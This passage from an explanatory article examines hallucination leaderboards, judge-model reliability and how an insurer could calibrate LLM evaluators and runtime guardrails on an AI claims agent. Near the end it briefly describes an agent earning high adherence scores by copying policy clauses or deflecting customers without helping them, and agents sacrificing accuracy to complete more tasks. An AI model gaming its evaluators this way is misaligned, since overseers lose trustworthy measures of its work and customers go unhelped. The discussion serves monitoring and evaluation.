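How much a score means depends partly on how many prompts each model faced. Twenty positions at five medium lengths make 100 prompts, and twenty at four long lengths make 80. *Models Ranked for Hallucinations*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, wrongly counts 60 tests in all. Even the correct totals can make the test look broader than it was, because Galileo's description mentions only one needle and one question. If the test worked that way, a perfect medium score means that a model found the same fact 100 times, which is little evidence that it would find a different one.

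For short texts, Galileo used four public datasets and two of its own but did not state how many questions it drew from them. The reader can still work out how many it would have needed. Take Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 0.97, and Gemini 1.5 Flash, with 0.94. If each answer simply passes or fails and both models face n questions, the standard error of the gap between them is:

SE = √(0.97 × 0.03/n + 0.94 × 0.06/n) = √(0.0855/n)

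With 100 questions, the standard error is 0.029, about the size of the gap, so chance could easily explain Claude's lead. A gap is usually considered reliable when it is about twice its standard error, which would take around 365 questions here. Separating Claude from GPT-4o, which scored 0.96, would take about 2,600. These estimates are cautious because ChainPoll can give partial scores, which vary less than a plain pass or fail, and because both models answered the same questions, so comparing their answers question by question would probably take fewer.

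The long texts allow a better check because the number of prompts is known. Gemini's 0.92 corresponds to six misses in 80 prompts, while Claude had none. If the two models were equally good and every prompt were an independent trial, all six misses would fall on the same model only about 3% of the time. The prompts were not independent, however. According to Galileo's full report, Gemini had trouble only at 80,000 tokens, so it missed six of twenty prompts there and none at 100,000. Length alone can't explain that pattern, which may come from something peculiar to that one text. Another annual report might have produced a different gap.

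Gemini 1.5 Flash cost $0.35 per million prompt tokens and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $3. On this evidence, a company with short documents had no firm reason to pay the difference. Galileo advised readers to pick three leading models for their task and test them on their own data.

### The publisher, the judge and the metric

Galileo sells Context Adherence, so a ranking by Context Adherence also advertises its product. But Galileo had no obvious reason to favour one model maker over another, and it published its method, including the context lengths, most of the datasets and the name of the judge model. The conflict of interest matters more for Galileo's claims about the metric. On its methodology page, Galileo claims that ChainPoll has "an 85% correlation with human feedback" but doesn't name the test behind the figure. The same page lists an AUROC of 0.60 for random guessing, which should score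 0.5.

An outsider could use the published method to build a needle test from any recent annual report, but could not reproduce the short-text scores exactly, because two of the six datasets are proprietary and Galileo has not published ChainPoll's original prompt in full.

Another concern is that GPT-4o was both the judge and one of the models being ranked. Galileo's guide *Mastering RAG* (Bhavsar and Friel, 2024) acknowledges that LLM judges tend to favour text they generated themselves. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still beat GPT-4o, so any favouritism was too weak to decide first place. It could still have raised GPT-4o's score on short texts by a hundredth or two, enough to change its rank among the models just below. It could have had little effect on the longer texts, because the judge was looking for one known answer. Favouritism is harder to rule out in the 2023 results, because ChainPoll then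 ran by default on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and an OpenAI model won every task.

Context Adherence passes a false answer if the supplied text contains the same error, as the shop's outdated returns page might. This is a more basic objection, but a company that uses RAG has chosen its documents and wants the model to follow them. A better model won't fix an outdated page, so the shop has to correct it.

### What human labels show about automatic judges

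All these scores are reliable only if an LLM can recognise an unsupported claim. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested this on hard cases. Most of the researchers worked at Vectara, which sells RAG software and publishes a rival ranking. They took passages on which existing detectors often disagreed, collected summaries of them by ten LLMs, and had eleven people mark the unsupported claims. Then they calculated each detector's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hallucinated summaries it flags and the share of sound ones it accepts. Random guessing would average 50%. GPT-4o scored 56%, and the best detector, GPT-4-Turbo, scored 58%.

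These figures overstate how often a judge errs on ordinary answers, because the researchers deliberately left out the easy cases. They also come from single verdicts, without ChainPoll's prompt or repetition, so the Index's judge may have done better. But many of the leading models' mistakes are likely to be subtle, and a judge that misses those can't rank the leaders reliably.

The human labels also produced a different order. GPT-4o had the fewest serious hallucinations, in 39% of its summaries, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet came fourth with 49%. Claude drops to seventh if the count also includes disputed claims and "benign" additions, which are absent from the passage but true or reasonable. This stricter count is closer to Context Adherence, which also penalizes true additions. Still, FaithBench tests summaries, while the Index tests answers to questions. FaithBench's ranking is also no firmer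 than Galileo's, because it rests on only about 60 summaries per model, and the ten-point gap between GPT-4o and Claude has a standard error of about nine points.

In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested newer judges against four sets of human labels. GPT-4o averaged 77% balanced accuracy with its best prompt. On FaithBench, the best ordinary method, which used OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, reached 69%. Part of the rise from 58% may be because the researchers left out the benign and disputed cases this time.

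A method called FaithJudge did much better. Before the judge model evaluates a summary, FaithJudge shows it other summaries of the same article, marked by human annotators. With o3-mini as judge, this raised balanced accuracy on FaithBench to 84%. FaithJudge suits a ranking, because every new model summarises the same articles and the human annotations can be reused. It would not suit the shop's chatbot, because there are no annotated answers to a question a customer has just asked.

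### From the Index to newer rankings

Galileo (2023) planned to update the Index every quarter, and in 2024 it promised an update every two quarters. It revised the 2024 page at least once, replacing Gemini 1.5 Flash with GPT-4o-mini as the best model for its cost, but no third edition appears to have followed. The models in the Index are now more than two years old, so it is no longer a guide to which model to buy.

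Galileo turned to evaluating agents instead. Its first Agent Leaderboard appeared in February 2025 and, according to eDiscovery Today's *Which AI Agent is the Best* (2025), compared 17 models using test data from four existing benchmarks. It ranked them by Tool Selection Quality, a score for choosing the right tool and giving it the right inputs. By July many models scored above 90%, and some may have been trained on the public test data. *Launching Agent Leaderboard v2* (Bhavsar, 2025) therefore introduced a new test with 100 invented customer conversations in each of five industries: banking, healthcare, investment, telecoms and insurance.

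In one simulated conversation, a bank customer about to leave for Europe wants to report a lost card, check a mortgage payment, set up automatic bill payments and complete several other tasks. One LLM plays the customer, and another simulates the responses of the bank's software. Anthropic's Claude judges the agent's tool calls, and a separate score, Action Completion, measures whether the agent met all the customer's goals. GPT-4.1 had the highest completion score, 62%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest tool selection score, 94%, but scored only 38% on completion, so a company that looked only at tool selection would have chosen an agent that often failed to meet all the customer's goals.

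This leaderboard is easier to check than the Index, because Galileo released the conversations and the code. The differences between models' scores are also more reliable. GPT-4.1 led Kimi K2, the best open-source model, by nine points over 500 conversations, which is nearly three times the standard error if each conversation counts as a pass or fail. But an average score can hide different faults. Splunk's *Evaluating AI Agents on Tool Calling and Planning* cites ToolFailBench, a July 2026 benchmark in which two open models of similar size differed by 89 percentage points on tasks that required no tool.

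Vectara's leaderboard is closer to the original Index. Tamber and colleagues reported in 2025 that it had covered more than 130 models. Each model summarises short articles (median length 217 words), and Vectara's own small detector estimates the share of summaries that contain a hallucination. Lower scores are better, unlike on the Index. When the detector judged whole summaries, its balanced accuracy averaged only about 66% on the four human-labelled datasets. Vectara has since added a second leaderboard that uses FaithJudge and also covers question answering and data-to-text writing.

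AA-Omniscience, a test from the independent firm Artificial Analysis, instead measures how often a model guesses when it does not know a fact. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong guesses among the questions the model did not answer correctly.

A rate of 60% would mean that a model guesses wrongly on 60% of the questions it doesn't answer correctly, not that 60% of its answers are wrong. Suppose one model answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 60% of the other 50, which makes 30 wrong answers. A second model answers only 200 correctly and guesses wrongly on 4% of the other 800, which makes 32. The second model is far more willing to admit ignorance, but it gives users slightly more wrong answers.

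Subtracting a model's AA-Omniscience hallucination rate from 1 does not give its Index score. The Index supplies a text that contains the information and averages over all of the model's answers. AA-Omniscience tests the model's own knowledge and calculates the rate only over the questions it did not answer correctly. A model that replies "I don't know" avoids a hallucination on AA-Omniscience but fails the Index's needle test, because the answer was in the text.

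## Putting the evaluators to work and checking them

Consider an insurer whose agent answers customers' questions from policy documents and can also open a claim. A customer writes that a pipe burst while she was away for six weeks, and asks whether her home policy covers the damage. It doesn't, because the policy excludes water damage in a home left unoccupied for more than 30 days. The insurer wants to catch answers that promise her cover she doesn't have. The procedure in Splunk's documentation comes down to six steps:

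1. Record traces from the agent.
2. Choose evaluators for the failures that matter most.
3. Test the evaluators on answers that people have labelled.
4. Correct the judge's prompt until it does well on the test and on real conversations.
5. Train a small model to replace the judge, if volume, speed or cost justifies the work.
6. Run the evaluator as a monitor or a guardrail.

### Recording traces and choosing evaluators

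Splunk organises the records at three levels. A span is one step, such as a document search. A trace covers one turn, from the customer's question to the agent's answer, and a session covers the whole conversation. The insurer has to decide how much of this to keep, because full records make failures easier to explain but contain customers' addresses and claims. If the insurer trims them, it should remove personal details and keep the retrieved policy sections, because Context Adherence checks the answer against those sections.

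The choice of evaluator depends on the failure:

| What went wrong | Evaluator | What it scores |
|---|---|---|
| The agent said the policy covers a home left empty for 60 days | Context Adherence | The answer |
| The agent described the cover for burst pipes but left out the 30-day exclusion | Completeness | The answer |
| The search fetched the motor policy | Context Relevance | The retrieved documents |
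| The agent answered every question but never opened the claim | Action Completion | The session |

The missing exclusion is easy to overlook because, as Splunk explains, an answer can have a perfect Context Adherence score and still omit relevant information. A team that checked only for hallucinations would pass the answer, though it could mislead the customer as badly as an invented rule.

Adding evaluators covers more kinds of failure but also brings more false alarms and higher running costs, so Splunk advises starting with the most relevant ones. A ready-made evaluator is the quickest way to start. If the insurer needs a rule of its own, Splunk's *How to Set Up Evals with LLM-as-Judge* recommends a pass-or-fail verdict instead of a five-point scale, one quality per judge, and explicit rules for difficult cases. For example, a rule might fail any answer that promises cover but omits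 an exclusion that applies.

### Testing against people's labels

Splunk lets a team test an evaluator on a single typed-in example, the last five logged records, or a labelled dataset. The first two tests are quick and will expose a broken prompt, but only the labelled dataset shows how often the evaluator is wrong. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the software reports macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. On a test with 5% hallucinated answers, an evaluator that passed everything would score only 0.49.

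Luna Studio, Splunk's tool for training small evaluators, requires at least 300 labelled rows, with 100 in each class. Splunk's *Prerequisites* recommends 1,000 to 3,000, while Galileo's *Test sets* suggests that most evaluators gain little beyond a few hundred. The margin of error helps settle the question. For a measured rate p on n rows, the usual 95% margin is:

margin ≈ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

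If the evaluator catches 95 of 100 hallucinated answers, the margin of error on that rate is about 4 percentage points either way. With 1,000 hallucinated answers and the same catch rate, it would be about 1.4. If the evaluator also wrongly flags 5% of 200 supported answers, the true rate of false alarms could plausibly be from 2% to 8%. For an insurer that gives 95,000 supported answers a day, that is 1,900 to 7,600 false alarms. A few hundred rows are enough to reject a poor evaluator, but they leave a lot of uncertainty about how a guardrail will perform on heavy traffic.

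If 5% of answers are hallucinated, staff would have to read about 2,000 randomly chosen answers to find 100 hallucinated ones. They could save time by reading only the answers an LLM judge flags, but the test would then leave out the hallucinations the judge misses. A reasonable compromise is to label many flagged answers and a random sample of the passed ones, then combine the two groups' error rates, weighting each by the group's share of live traffic.

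Claims handlers should do the labelling because they know whether a house counts as unoccupied when a neighbour sleeps there twice a week, and an engineer probably doesn't. Lacey, in *Your Evals Are Wrong 20% of the Time*, says generic judge prompts give different verdicts from people in 20 to 30% of cases in a new field. Lacey was Galileo's head of product marketing and cites no study for that range, but the problem is plausible. Handlers will sometimes disagree with one another too, usually because the rule is ambiguous. Two of them could label the same 50 answers, settle their differences and write down the rule before labelling the rest.

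A test that measures only agreement with an LLM judge is much weaker. If the judge is right about 90% of answers and a small model agrees with it on 95%, the small model's accuracy could be anywhere from 85% to 95%. If both miss the 30-day exclusion, the test counts their shared mistake as a success.

This weakness affects the Evaluation Tuner, Splunk's newer tool for staff who don't program. According to Splunk, it expands a few dozen expert labels into thousands of training examples, trains an evaluator, and compares it with the LLM judge on new conversations. Staff then review each disagreement, so they won't see the cases that both models got wrong. The insurer should therefore also test the new evaluator on its own labelled answers.

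### Correcting the judge and training its replacement

An engineer can rewrite a poor judge prompt by hand, which gives full control over the wording but requires knowledge of both prompts and insurance. With Autotune, as Splunk describes it, a claims handler marks a wrong verdict, enters the right one and explains why, and the software rewrites the prompt. The team can inspect and test the changes before publishing them, and can return to an earlier version.

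Lacey reports that five corrections raised F1 from 0.87 to 0.97 on one company's dataset and from 0.67 to 0.84 on another, which tested Context Adherence. Further corrections, up to 48, made little difference. These are large gains, but the post doesn't give the size of either dataset. Splunk's *Agent and model evaluation* promises accuracy of around 95% from about five examples, which is hard to reconcile with the F1 of 0.84.

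The team has to measure any gain on answers it didn't use for corrections, because the new prompt may work only on the few it did use. The labels may also need rechecking. Lacey mentions "criteria drift", a term from researchers at Berkeley for how grading answers changes people's idea of a good one. The handlers may judge the first fifty answers by a looser standard than the last fifty.

Once the judge works, the insurer can keep it or train a small model to replace it. Keeping it makes sense if the insurer checks only a sample, since the judge's output also includes explanations for its verdicts. A small model makes more sense for scoring every answer, or for a guardrail that has to respond while the customer waits.

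Luna Studio, which is available only to enterprise customers, generates about 2,000 training examples from 20% of the labelled test set. Palackel and Lacey explain in *Evals You Can Trust Without the Bill* that the software keeps the remaining rows for the final test. A set of 300 rows with 100 hallucinations would therefore have about 80 hallucinations left for that test, and the margin of error on a 95% catch rate would grow to nearly 5 points.

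The LLM judge's prompt also determines which generated examples enter the training set, so the small model learns the judge's mistakes. Palackel and Lacey call the prompt "the ceiling". Splunk suggests accepting the small model only if its F1 is within about 5 points of the judge's on the same human-labelled test. Training usually takes a few hours, but building the test set can take from days to several weeks.

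### When to block, warn or call in a person

Every guardrail has a cut-off and an action. According to Splunk, when the evaluator's confidence that an answer breaks the rule reaches the cut-off, the guardrail can deny, steer or observe. "Deny" blocks the request. "Steer" makes the agent change course according to written instructions, for example by passing the customer to the claims desk. "Observe" lets the answer through and can add a log entry or a warning.

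The harm a guardrail does depends heavily on how common hallucinations are. Suppose the agent gives 100,000 answers a day, 5% of them hallucinated, and the evaluator is right 95% of the time on both good and bad answers. The guardrail blocks 4,750 of the 5,000 bad answers, but also 4,750 of the 95,000 good ones, so half its blocks are mistakes.

The same calculation is less favourable for GPT-4.1. In Splunk's internal test of Context Adherence, half the answers were unsupported, and about 90% of GPT-4.1's flags were right. With the same error rates on the insurer's traffic, only about 32% of its flags would be right.

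The insurer's dashboard would also mislead anyone who took it literally. The 95% evaluator flags 9,500 answers, or 9.5%, although only 5% are hallucinated. The team can correct for this with the error rates from its labelled test:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate) = (0.095 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.05

Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The middle row of this table repeats the example above, and the other two rows use invented but realistic rates.

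| Cut-off | Bad answers caught | Bad answers missed | Good answers blocked | Share of blocks that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (blocks more) | 4,950 | 50 | 14,250 | 74% |
| Middle | 4,750 | 250 | 4,750 | 50% |
| High (blocks less) | 4,000 | 1,000 | 950 | 19% |

The best cut-off depends on what each error costs. Suppose each blocked answer goes to the claims desk and costs $5 of staff time. The high cut-off is then cheapest if a missed hallucination costs the insurer less than about $30 on average, and the low one is cheapest if it costs more than about $240. A wrong answer about opening hours costs almost nothing, so a warning in the log is enough. A false promise of cover could cost thousands of dollars, so a doubtful answer should go to a person. The insurer should block any payment by the agent until someone approves it, because a payment is harder to reverse than a wrong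 answer is to correct.

Several guardrails together block more good answers than any one of them alone. Splunk's *Runtime AI guardrails* explains that the most restrictive decision applies. If five evaluators each wrongly flag 5% of good answers, and their errors are independent, together they block about 23%. The insurer can avoid much of this overblocking by starting with "observe", having claims handlers check the flagged answers for a week or two, and then blocking only where the evaluator proves reliable.

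### What the checks cost

At 4,000 tokens each, 100,000 answers a day come to 400 million tokens. One evaluator would cost $8 a day at the $0.02 per million tokens that Bronsdon gave for Luna-2. But the totals in Galileo's online calculator, *Luna eval cost at scale*, imply a Luna price of about $0.12 per million, six times as much, or $48 a day. Luna is much cheaper at either price than GPT-4o as a judge, which the calculator lists at $3.25 per million, or $1,300 a day. GPT-4o is an old model by now, and a newer judge would cost the insurer $400 a day for every dollar of its price per million tokens.

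Splunk lets customers reduce the cost gap by scoring only a chosen percentage of traces. Scoring 5% of the insurer's answers with GPT-4o would cost $65 a day, not much more than the higher estimate for scoring all of them with Luna. A sample of 5,000 answers is also enough to estimate the flagged share to within about one percentage point, so a company that only wants to track trends may not need a small model.

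Palackel and Lacey object that sampling misses rare failures, which is only partly right at this volume. A failure in 0.1% of answers would happen about 100 times a day, and a 5% sample would include about five of them. That is enough to notice the problem, but the sample would miss the bad answers given to the other 95 customers. A smaller insurer with 1,000 answers a day would have one such failure daily and might wait about three weeks for one to appear in the sample. Splunk's sampling rules can help, for example by scoring every trace tagged as a claim and 5% of the rest.

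### How the set-up goes wrong

A low Context Adherence score doesn't always mean that the model invented something. In Splunk's tutorial, an agent gets a low score because it plans a trip without knowing the destination, dates or budget, and supplying those details fixes the problem. Likewise, if the search fetched the motor policy, the insurer's agent could answer the burst-pipe question correctly from general knowledge and still get a low score. If Context Relevance is low too, engineers should repair the search before they conclude that the model is at fault.

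Changes to the policy cause a different problem. Suppose the insurer extends the limit for unoccupied homes from 30 days to 60, but the judge's prompt still uses 30. The evaluator will start to flag correct answers, mostly those given to customers with the new policy. Rerunning the old test helps after a change of judge model, but it won't reveal this problem because its labels also use the old rule. The team therefore needs new labels at regular intervals.

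Even after someone corrects the rule, old versions can stay in use. Splunk stores each evaluator from Luna Studio as a fixed snapshot, so correcting one means training and registering a new one. Attaching a guardrail to an agent creates a copy, and according to Splunk's *Create a control*, later edits to the original don't change existing copies. An insurer with six agents could tighten a cut-off in the original guardrail and leave all six on the old setting.

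An agent can also get every step right and still fail the customer. It might explain the exclusion accurately, find the claim form and ask for photographs, but never submit the claim. Splunk applies Action Advancement to single traces and Action Completion to whole sessions, so high Action Advancement scores with low Action Completion scores suggest this failure. Splunk's labelled-dataset test doesn't support session-level evaluators, so the insurer has to export a sample of sessions and compare the evaluator's verdicts with those of its handlers.

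Teams may also learn to raise an evaluator's score without improving the answers. An agent that copies out policy clauses or tells everyone to phone the office makes few unsupported claims, so it can earn excellent Context Adherence scores without helping anyone. Splunk's *Action Completion* warns of the opposite risk, sacrificing accuracy or safety to complete more tasks. The usual sign of either problem is that one score rises while another falls or complaints stay the same. A random sample that handlers label each month and nobody uses for tuning would show whether the answers had improved.

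All these checks look for failures that somebody expected. Splunk's Signals feature searches traces for patterns that Splunk says the chosen evaluators might miss. It may suggest what to test next, but a person still needs to confirm its findings.

### What monitoring can assure

If the evaluator in the worked example performs as well on live traffic as in its test, blocking reduces hallucinations from 5% of all answers to about 0.3% of those that reach customers. That is a substantial gain, even though the evaluator also blocks 4,750 good answers. Results from real customers would be better evidence, but neither Galileo nor Splunk appears to have published any showing how many live answers people checked, who labelled them and how often the evaluator was wrong.

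The insurer is also checking itself. It chooses the evaluator, the labels and the cut-off, and can change any of them. In an independent audit, someone outside the company would decide what to test and what counts as a failure.

An auditor could use the insurer's Splunk logs, which record what the agent proposed, which policy applied and whether the guardrail allowed it. The logs are evidence that a check took place, but not that the verdict was right. To test the verdicts, the auditor could draw 300 answers at random from those the guardrail passed and have independent claims experts read them. If the experts found no hallucinations, the true rate among passed answers would probably be below 1%.
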